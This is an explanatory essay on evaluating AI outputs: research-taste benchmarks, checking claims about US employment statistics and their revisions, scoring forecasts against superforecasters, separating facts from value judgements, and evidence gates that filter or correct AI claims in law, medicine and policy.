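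For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. *TASTE* uses pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

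On the 92 pairs that remained, other researchers' scores agreed with the answer key an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

Before filtering, two researchers' initial preferences between proposals for the same question matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering together raised agreement to 68%. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement afterwards was 49% across all levels of confidence. The improvement came from the minority of judgements in which researchers were strongly confident, so the experts provide no usable answer key for most pairs of proposals.

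The schedule gave the researchers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, which a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought too short for a considered opinion. Even experts who all agree can be wrong about which project will succeed, and nobody carried out the proposals to check.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses experiments to measure a model's research taste on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so better programming skill gives no advantage. The benchmark measures how much computing the experiments need to reach a given score. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the expert's taste.

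The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the experiments, but the human baseline depends on who took part. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each problem as the baseline. They have kept the problems private so that future models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from reproducing the results.

TasteVal supplies the problem and a way to score progress on it, while TASTE tests the ability to judge which problem and plan are better. An experiment could also settle part of that question if research teams carried out both proposals in a sample of pairs. They would learn which project produced a clear result, but someone would still have to judge which result mattered more.

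## Records, forecasts and value judgements in public policy

Governments can rarely wait for a replication before they act. They rely on official counts, comparisons and forecasts, and an AI system that advises them may run all of these together. Suppose a senator's aide asks about AI and employment and gets this answer:

> White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The country is now 1.5 million white-collar jobs short. AI is the cause, and the losses will continue. The government should respond.

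Both figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, add that the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers behind the report think companies are failing to hire people rather than laying them off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The answer omits this caution, so a checker could mark down its claim about AI just by reading the source.

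RAISE US has an interest in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. This is a reason to look at how the researchers chose their comparisons, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

### How an official jobs figure is made

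The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs two monthly surveys. In one, employers report how many people are on their payrolls. According to SJV Sun's *Employment growth through March revised downward*, this payroll survey covers about 121,000 businesses and government agencies with 631,000 worksites. In the other, households report who is working and who is looking for work. The household survey includes farm workers and many self-employed people, whom the payroll survey leaves out.

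Definitions also affect the result. A person without a job generally counts as unemployed only if they have looked for one in the past four weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment in January 2026 at 7.4 million people, or 4.3% of the labour force. Another 5.8 million people wanted a job but had not looked recently or could not start one. Counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7.4%.

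The bureau's monthly release groups payroll jobs by industry, so it has no "white-collar" category. Professional and business services include many of the cleaners and security guards who work in offices, while a hospital's accountants fall under health care. A count by occupation would sort these people differently. New kinds of work make counting harder still, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains.

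An AI checker can verify the fall of 700,000 once it knows which jobs the researchers counted. It would add up the same categories for April 2023 and the latest month, using one release of the data for both. Figures from different releases could produce a false rise or fall, because the bureau revises its counts.

### A revision of 898,000 jobs

The payroll survey can't include new businesses immediately, and businesses that have closed don't answer it. The bureau accounts for both with a statistical model. It also revises each monthly figure twice as late replies arrive, and once a year it adjusts the whole series to match unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers file.

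The adjustment in February 2026 was unusually large. It lowered the estimated number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000, or 862,000 before seasonal adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gives the unadjusted change as 0.5% of all jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The estimate of job growth for 2025 fell by more than two-thirds.

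| Payroll employment, seasonally adjusted | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs in March 2025 | 159,275,000 | 158,377,000 |
| Change in January 2025 | +111,000 | −48,000 |
| Change in April 2025 | +158,000 | +108,000 |
| Change over the whole of 2025 | +584,000 | +181,000 |

The figure for January 2025 went from a gain to a loss. But the bureau treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so neither figure was strong evidence that employment had changed.

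The year before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) had lowered its job count for March 2024 by 589,000. Each of these revisions is about as large as the white-collar decline in the AI's answer, although the revisions cover all jobs. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) reports a much smaller preliminary estimate for the next revision, −79,000 for March 2026.

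A revised figure can be less accurate than the original. Baker suggests that employers may have reported undocumented immigrants in the payroll survey but left them out of their tax filings. If so, some of the jobs that the bureau removed from its count in 2024 and 2025 were real. Baker finds some support in the large revisions for hotels, restaurants and food processing, but calls for a closer look.

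Official figures also depend on officials being free to publish unwelcome ones. SJV Sun reports that after the bureau lowered its counts for May and June 2025 by a combined 258,000 jobs, President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of manipulating data.

### Which version to mark an answer against

An AI system that put job growth in 2025 at 584,000 would have matched the official record in January 2026 but been wrong in March 2026, because the figure had been revised. An answer key for such statistics therefore needs dates, as one for legal questions does. Economists call the dated versions of a statistic *vintages*.

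The right vintage depends on the question. If a user asks what the bureau announced on a given day, the original figure stays correct even after later revisions. If the user asks how many jobs the economy added, the fairest standard is the latest figure published before the system answered. A system without web access may not know that figure, but an answer based on an older one is still out of date. To measure how close the answer came to the truth, researchers should use the newest vintage, even though nobody could have known it when the system answered.

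A good answer in January 2026 would have warned that the bureau expected to lower its March 2025 count by an estimated 911,000. The bureau had published this estimate in September 2025, in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). A checker can give credit for the warning, which a simple comparison with 584,000 would miss.

Sometimes an official figure does not exist. The US government shutdown prevented the household survey from collecting data for October 2025, so any official unemployment rate that an AI system gives for that month is fabricated.

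### Whether 1.5 million jobs are missing

The shortfall in white-collar jobs is an estimate, because no survey measures it directly. The researchers extended the growth in white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, so the estimated shortfall is about 1.5 million.

The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If white-collar employment had been expected to grow half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, the projection would now be about 1.1 million jobs lower and the shortfall would be 400,000. The period chosen for the trend also includes the 2008 financial crisis. A trend that started at the low point after the crisis would probably be steeper, making the shortfall larger. Slower population growth could justify a flatter trend.

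As with the reanalyses of published studies, several choices are defensible and give different numbers. An AI checker can redo the calculation with other start dates and report the range, but it can't establish which path employment would have followed. The word "short" in the AI's answer also suggests that the jobs ought to exist.

### Whether AI is the cause

The effect of AI on white-collar employment is the number of white-collar jobs today minus the number there would be if companies had not adopted AI. Nobody can observe the second number. The 2005–19 trend is a poor substitute for it, because an economy without AI would still have had the pandemic hiring boom and the rise in interest rates that followed.

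The timing of the decline doesn't distinguish between these causes. April 2023 was five months after the release of ChatGPT, but also about a year after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. Few companies had reorganised their work around AI by then, so AI probably didn't start the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Comparing industries is more informative, because higher interest rates affected all of them to some degree. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the broader economy. This comparison, which economists call a *difference-in-differences*, measures the effect of AI only if the share would have changed equally in both groups without AI. That is doubtful, since technology companies had hired unusually heavily after the pandemic and may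 have cut back on junior staff anyway.

An analysis by the accounting firm PwC seems to conflict with that finding, because headcount grew faster at AI-heavy companies than at the least exposed ones (Fortune, 2026). But successful companies may have more money to spend on AI, and they may take customers from rivals that then shrink. Both findings can also be true, because a company can hire more people overall but fewer beginners.

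Some reports state a cause outright, as in Palmer's (2026) *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, which covers a report on graduates in computer science and related fields. An AI system could cite that headline accurately and pass a check that the source supports the claim, but a checker couldn't learn from the headline what the study compared or how it ruled out other reasons for a bad job market.

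The best way to rule out other causes is a randomised experiment. A bank could randomly choose half of its branches to get an AI system, then compare hiring in the two groups a year later. With enough branches, the groups would otherwise be similar, apart from chance differences, so the branches without AI would show roughly what would have happened at the others without it.

Nobody can randomise AI across a whole economy, so researchers also look for *natural experiments*, in which outside events create similar groups. If one state's insurance regulator took two years longer than its neighbour's to approve AI for processing claims, researchers could compare the employment of claims clerks in the two states. The comparison would be convincing if a staff shortage at the regulator caused the delay, but not if the regulator delayed approval because clerks were already losing their jobs.

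Even a sound result may not apply elsewhere. Claims clerks do more routine work than lawyers, so AI may affect them differently, and an experiment with a 2024 model may greatly understate what a 2026 model does. A result may also not hold at a larger scale. RAISE US is starting with programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. If a pilot trains 200 people in a city with 300 suitable vacancies, most may find work, but if it trains 3,000, most could not.

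An AI checker can test whether a source's design supports a causal claim and whether the answer mentions the main rival explanations. If it has the data, it can also test whether the industries or states followed similar trends before AI arrived. Reading more articles about the same trend won't supply the missing comparison. On this evidence, an answer can defensibly say that AI may be contributing, but not that it is the cause.

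### Turning a prediction into a question

The answer also predicts that the losses will continue. Figures for October 2026 give some reason to doubt this. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that about 70,000 of that month's 165,000 new jobs were in professional and business services. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that the same sector and finance led a rise in job openings, though the hiring rate held steady. One month of preliminary data can't settle whether the prediction is right, and the answer doesn't include a test that would.

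A forecast needs a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what will count as the event, by what date, and according to which source. A forecast that AI will reduce white-collar employment could be turned into this question: "In the first release that includes December 2027, will the Bureau of Labor Statistics report fewer jobs in professional and business services than in December 2026?" Anyone will be able to look up the answer, but the question doesn't cover every white-collar job, and it leaves out AI because no official series records why a job disappeared.

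Careless wording leads to disputes even when everyone accepts the source. Suppose two people had bet on whether the bureau would lower its March 2025 job count by at least 900,000. The preliminary estimate was a cut of 911,000, but the final figures were 898,000 and 862,000, so both people could claim to have won unless the bet's rules specified which figure to use. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that AI systems in the company's own trials wrote ambiguous rules and assumed data that did not exist.

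### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score, used in the competition on predicting replications, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It can score any set of yes-or-no forecasts made as probabilities. This example uses real outcomes and invented forecasters.

| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's squared gap | Forecaster B | B's squared gap |
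|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the preliminary revision for March 2026 be upward? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will the economy add over 100,000 jobs in October 2026? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the October 2026 job openings rate exceed 4.5%? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | | | **0.16** | | **0.22** |

B was nearly perfect on two questions but loses because of one confident mistake.

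Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

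A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Berger (2026) predicted in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that the March 2026 revision was more likely to be upward than downward, a day or two before the bureau published a preliminary estimate of −79,000. If "more likely" meant 55%, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome is 0.30, barely worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip, but if it meant 90%, the squared difference is 0.81. The bureau won't publish the final revision until February 2027, and last year's figure changed by 49,000 between the preliminary and final estimates.

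### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench is a live benchmark that tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, the questions come from prediction markets, such as Polymarket, and from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. The human standard is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

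The gap between language models and human superforecasters has narrowed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

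AI systems probably matched superforecasters a few months earlier than projected. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by summer 2026. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The system also ranked above them on market questions, which often concern one-off events and require more judgement.

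This is evidence that AI systems match superforecasters, not that they outperform them, and the comparison is indirect. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered entirely different ones. The benchmark adjusts for each question's difficulty, but the institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

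The adjustment may have large effects. Good Judgment puts the superforecasters' April 2026 score on market questions at 80.3, on a scale where a coin flip scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's August files, puts it at 75.6, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. The score probably changed because the benchmark re-estimated the difficulty of its questions. That would shift AI scores too, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

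The superforecasters' market score also comes from only 57 questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster had a 24% chance of beating a perfect one over 50 questions. When many AI systems enter, one may rank above the humans by luck, an objection some superforecasters raised in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

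Some AI systems may owe their scores on market questions to other people's judgement. When GPT-4.5 could see the market's forecasts, its own had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Copying the market is a reasonable way to make forecasts, but it reveals little about a system's own forecasting ability. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial interest in such criticisms, but the ForecastBench team itself reported the copying. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems on Metaculus, another forecasting platform.

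### Slow forecasts and forecasts that change the outcome

ForecastBench has questions about periods from a week to ten years, but most of those that have resolved are short-term. Accurate forecasts of next month's interest rates are weak evidence that a system can forecast employment in 2035. Until the long-term forecasts resolve, a checker can only score the system's shorter ones and test whether the long-term ones are consistent. For example, a system shouldn't think a fall of at least two million jobs is more likely than a fall of at least one million by the same date. The delay also limits how much developers can use outcomes to reward forecasts in training.

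A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. NPower (2026), a nonprofit, held discussions with employers in November 2025 and found that they were not yet replacing junior workers with AI. But many were hiring experienced people and contractors rather than junior workers, partly because they were unsure which jobs AI would change. If forecasts of job losses add to that uncertainty, junior hiring may fall before AI can do the work. The forecasters would get good scores and might wrongly conclude that they had understood what AI can do.

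A useful warning can also score badly, as when a forecast of heavy job losses persuades Congress to pay for new jobs and the losses never come. Forecasters can partly avoid this by predicting employment both with and without the programme, but only one of those predictions can ever be checked. The difference between them isn't necessarily the programme's effect, either. Congress is more likely to act if the job market is already getting worse, so a forecaster could sensibly predict higher unemployment with the programme than without it, even if the programme reduces unemployment.

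An AI checker can test whether a forecast has a clear rule for deciding if it came true, apply that rule once the forecast's date has passed, and calculate a score over many questions. Before that date, it can compare the forecast's probability with past frequencies and other forecasts, but it shouldn't mark the forecast true or false.

### Facts and values

Even if everything else in the aide's answer were true, it would not follow that the government should respond. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. The aide's answer needs another premise, such as that governments should protect people from suddenly losing their livelihoods. On this view, facts can show what each policy would do but not which result is better.

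Irwin and Brown describe a disagreement of this sort. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economics, wants the government to maintain full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create work in areas such as caregiving and education. Economists can test his claim that tight job markets lead to better wages and conditions. But someone could accept that claim and still prefer cash, because it leaves people free to decide how to spend their time.

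Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses does not justify inaction. Suppose a programme costs taxpayers $10 billion and would save workers $50 billion if job losses were large, but nothing otherwise. If every dollar counts equally, the programme is worth the money when the probability of large job losses is above 20%. If a dollar matters twice as much to a laid-off worker as to the average taxpayer, the threshold falls to 10%. A forecaster can estimate the probability, but how much weight to give the worker's dollar is a value judgement.

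Some value judgements are better supported than others. A policy argument loses support if it relies on a false claim about wages, or if it treats similar cases differently for no good reason. Someone who favours compensating coal miners for jobs lost to climate policy, but not clerks for jobs lost to AI, has to point to a relevant difference, perhaps that the government caused the miners' losses. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described justification as adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

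Two people can go through this process carefully and still disagree. Scientists can also be left with rival theories that fit all the data, but they often know what new measurement would decide between them. Sperling and a supporter of cash payments could agree on every measurement and remain opposed. Some philosophers hold that one of them would still be right, but a checker would have no agreed way to find out which, so its verdict would be another opinion.

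Professional fact-checkers often disagree about how false a checkable claim is, and they have even less basis for rating a value judgement. An AI checker should therefore not mark "the government should respond" as true or false. It can check the factual premises, identify the value premise the answer left unstated, and test whether the conclusion follows from these premises. It can also look for inconsistencies in the answer and important objections it omits.

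Developers can test the checker for political bias. They could give it two arguments with equally good evidence and reasoning, one for public jobs and one for cash payments. If it consistently scores one higher, its scores probably reflect the political position as well as the quality of the argument.

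## Accepting only claims that come with evidence

An evidence gate is a rule that lets a claim through only if it comes with evidence that passes a stated check. The burden of proof falls on the AI system, so a claim that nobody has shown to be wrong still doesn't reach the reader unless something supports it. A typical gate has four steps:

1. *Extract*: Software splits the answer into separate claims.
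2. *Find evidence*: It follows the citation for each claim or searches for a source.
3. *Test*: It checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. In law, it also has to check that the authority is current and applies to the case.
4. *Decide*: It passes the claim, narrows it to what the evidence supports, withholds it or refers it to a person.

Suppose the councillor's answer about the 20 mph limit goes through such a gate, and the 2016 study turns out to be real.

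| Claim | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 study found fewer injuries on roads where the limit fell to 20. | The study exists and reports this. | Pass |
| Drivers on your road average 27. | There is no source. | Withhold |
| A lower limit will reduce injuries there. | The study covers other roads. | Narrow "will" to "may" |
| The council should adopt it. | The answer depends partly on values. | Refer to the councillors |

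The gate withholds the claim about average speed only for lack of a source, so the claim could be exactly right.

### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims, 70 of them true, and a gate passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Now suppose the same gate is used in a field where fewer true claims have written support, so only 40% of the true claims pass.

| | Well-documented field | Thinly documented field |
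|---|---|---|
| True claims passed | 63 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| False claims passed | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| All claims passed | 69 | 34 |
| Share of passed claims that are true | 91% | 82% |
| True claims lost | 7 | 42 |
| Share of withheld claims that are true | 23% | 64% |

Before the gate, the odds that a claim is true are 70 to 30. The gate multiplies these odds by the pass rate for true claims divided by the pass rate for false ones, which is 90/20 = 4.5 in the well-documented field but only 40/20 = 2 in the thinly documented one. For 91% of accepted claims to be true in the thinly documented field too, the gate would have to pass only 9% of false claims instead of 20%, while still passing 40% of true ones.

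The last row shows what a reader can infer when a claim is withheld. The claim is probably false in the well-documented field, but in the thinly documented field it is probably true, and only slightly less likely to be true than a claim nobody has checked. In a small real example from *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), the system declined to judge 6 of 95 claims, three of which were true.

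Law, medicine and policy are often thinly documented. A physician may know that a patient won't keep taking a drug, and a lawyer may know how a local judge runs hearings, without any document to cite. Even general medical questions often lack good studies. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) notes that in some specialties, high-quality evidence supports fewer than 20% of daily medical decisions. In policy, the comparison needed to support a claim may never have been made. Yet someone making a false claim can sometimes cite a weak study or a marketing page.

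*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested AI systems on patient records. Among their claims about patients that lacked proper grounding, the evidence could not settle three to five times as many as it contradicted.

### How much a strict gate removes

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the downsides of strictly filtering claims. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, answered 60 questions from each of three sets after up to three rounds of searching. The filter scored each claim by how closely it resembled a relevant document and deleted those below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 95% of answers would contain no unsupported claims.

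The gate met its target, with about 96% to 97% of answers containing no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% without it. But only 4% to 31% of claims passed the gate, and 49% to 90% of answers were left empty.

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. In the model and question set with the most empty answers, only 9.7% of answers had anything left in them. The failures, 2.8% to 4.2% of all answers, must all have been among these, so 29% to 43% of the answers a reader would see contained an unsupported claim. Without the gate, the figure across the question sets was 24% to 44%, so the gate may not have helped those readers. A likely reason is that the score measures how closely a sentence resembles its source, not whether the source supports it. A sentence with the wrong date resembles its source almost as closely as one with the right date.

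A gate with a better check can be much more effective. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests Jev, a *decision model* that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. At the strictest setting, Jev judged 35.2% of claims and left the other 64.8% for someone else to deal with. Of the claims it accepted, 97.1% had support.

### Three designs

Bowers and Ludäscher offer their prime-number certificate and their map of the legal arguments in the hotel-website case as examples of a general design called TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results). A TAIR system returns each answer with an *evidence structure* like these, chosen to suit the field and the user. One model proposes kinds of evidence, another selects among them, and others build the evidence and score it. If the score is too low, an analyst model looks for gaps. In law, it might check whether the new case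 is relevantly similar to the precedent. The user then examines the evidence sceptically and can demand more.

TAIR makes it easier to see what an answer depends on, but nobody has evaluated it yet. Its scoring step is also much weaker in law than in mathematics, because it consists of a model's judgement and some structural checks.

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, is more concerned with what a system should do when the evidence falls short. On high-stakes subjects, it may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "undetermined" and give one of four reasons:

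- *Evidence*: The available sources don't meet the required standard.
- *Scope*: The system can't confirm where a source comes from or whether it applies.
- *Model*: The system's own calculation doesn't settle the matter.
- *Compute*: The system ran out of time or computing power.

In Jülich's invented example, journalists accuse an energy minister of corruptly leasing oil reserves. The system scores the evidence for corruption from 0 to 1 and may assert the allegation only if the score is certain to be at least 0.7. After the first press reports, the score could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.81, so the system answers "undetermined". Then a congressional committee publishes documents and sworn testimony, the range narrows to 0.76–0.84, and the system may assert the allegation. If the inquiry had cleared the minister, the range might have been 0.12–0.29, and the system could have denied the allegation.

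Jülich also argues that the third answer is unavoidable. A system that always answers yes or no with a valid certificate must be able to decide every question it accepts. No system can do that for accusations against politicians, so any system must either refuse some questions or sometimes answer without a certificate.

The certificate shows only that the system's score is above 0.7, not that the minister is corrupt. Jülich accepts this and leaves the choice of threshold to public institutions. A company could also manipulate the number of "undetermined" answers by narrowing the questions its system accepts or giving it too little computing power to find an answer. Jülich therefore wants outside auditors to monitor these settings.

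Another design arranges the checks in layers. Ordinary software handles questions with exact answers, such as whether a DOI works, a quotation matches or a journal has retracted a paper. A model then judges whether each source supports its claim, and experts interpret evidence that is ambiguous or conflicting. This saves the experts' time, but they see only the claims that the earlier layers send them, so they miss any claim whose source the model has confidently misread.

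The three approaches differ in how they would handle the claim that a lower limit will reduce injuries on the councillor's road. TAIR would map the arguments for and against, including whether the roads in the study were similar to this one. Jülich's rule would probably label the claim "undetermined" for lack of evidence. The layered design would confirm that the study exists and have a traffic engineer judge whether its roads were similar enough. A council could combine all three by giving the engineer the map and treating the claim as undetermined until the engineer replied.

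### When the right legal authority is missing

A gate that accepts only legal claims with supporting authority must detect when none of the available authorities fits. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions that cite a case and summarise its holding. In each of the 5,314 test questions, the summary is removed and a model must choose the right one from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 questions replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer.

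Four decision models and six ordinary language models took the test. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

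Accuracy on the original test does not show these differences. Gemini and pplx-decider both scored about 88% on that test, where the right holding was always present, but pplx-decider was much more likely than Gemini to pick a wrong holding when the right one was missing. Jev was the most cautious, though it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings.

Demir then built a gate that accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. On the 3,720 questions kept for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, in which a lawyer has to look even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The gate is therefore worth using if a wrong citation is at least 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and in a court filing it is presumably far worse than that.

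The lawyer has to handle more than 12.7% of all questions, because that figure leaves out the questions with no right holding. Those make up about 31% of the test, and wrong citations account for at most 9.4 of those percentage points. At least a third of all questions therefore ended without an accepted holding, compared with a little over a fifth for Gemini alone.

These were mostly small, cheap models with little time to reason, so stronger ones may do better. The test also covers only one way an authority can be missing. An overruled holding may be harder to reject because it still fits the passage.

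### Checking medical answers fact by fact

A gate can also correct claims instead of withholding them. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested such a system, which ran on GPT-4o:

1. It answers a question using passages from medical guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into single facts, typically seven.
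3. It fetches seven new passages for each fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Medically trained raters examined the results for 215 questions in four sets. The tumour board questions came from real patients whose treatment a hospital team had discussed.

| | Prostate cancer | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
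|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong facts that the system caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged facts that were really wrong | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers that improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers that got worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The researchers had adjusted the system using the prostate cancer set, so the 78% is probably an overestimate of its general performance. On the other sets, the system let through about half of the wrong facts. The improvement in half of the tumour board answers is the most striking result, but only one supervised rater assessed that set, while four physicians independently rated the combined prostate and breast cancer set.

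The abstract reports that the method detected up to 80% of hallucinations, a figure that comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the prostate cancer questions. The GPT-4o system detected 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations in the four sets. Each percentage is based on only a few cases, because hallucinations made up no more than 2% of the facts.

Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with *self-refine*, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without checking each fact against a guideline. On a benchmark of adherence to medical guidelines, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, but self-refine raised it to 28.3. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, fact-checking did better, scoring 24.6 to self-refine's 21.0. Self-refine may have helped GPT-4o more because the benchmark rewards complete answers, and self-refine can add a missing recommendation,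 while fact-checking works only on facts already in the answer. Fact-checking also used about ten times as much text as writing the original answer, but it lets readers trace each fact to a guideline passage.

### Objections to gates

Claims are more likely to pass a gate when people have written about their subject. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) tested search systems on African businesses, many of which have little presence on the web. For a quarter of the requested details, an automated search could not determine whether the information was available at all. Jülich warns that groups with poor data may receive more "undetermined" answers and therefore more delays, and recommends tracking these answers by group and giving people a quick route to a human decision. A gate can also accept new evidence from outside the web, such as a phone call to the business.

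A gate may also treat an unsupported claim as false. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, gives its AI judge a rule against this, because a judge without the rule tends to mark claims as refuted when the evidence doesn't mention them. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), about 30% of the errors sampled from a climate benchmark involved confusing "not enough information" with "refuted". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in one competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

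Missing evidence sometimes justifies answering "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allows this only when the evidence is complete for the exact question. If a council keeps a full register of its speed-limit orders and none covers a road, a checker can conclude that the council has not changed the limit there. Failing to find an order through a web search would not be enough. To avoid a similar problem, Vladika and colleagues let their system use the patient's description as a source. Otherwise it might have marked a patient's age as false because no guideline mentioned it.

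Counting sources is a poor way to resolve conflicts between them, partly because several papers may report the same study. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 evidence from a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When they asked which of two further papers came from a different trial, it answered correctly all ten times. But when they asked it to combine the evidence, it counted a second paper from the original trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same happened with two other treatments. In two later examples, an instruction to group papers by study reduced the error from four attempts in five to none. These are few examples, but the instruction is easy to add.

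Counting the studies on each side of a claim is not enough, even when the studies are independent. Krishna and colleagues' materials include one study in which vitamin D with calcium reduced falls among older people, and another in which a large annual dose of vitamin D increased them. Counting gives a tie, but the dose may explain the difference. A gate could therefore pass the claim that the effect seems to depend on the dose, or refer the conflict to a specialist. Counting arguments has the same weakness, because one strong argument can outweigh ten weak ones. In Bowers and Ludäscher's legal example, the model found 21 arguments for letting the tester sue and 19 against, and concluded that the case was close.

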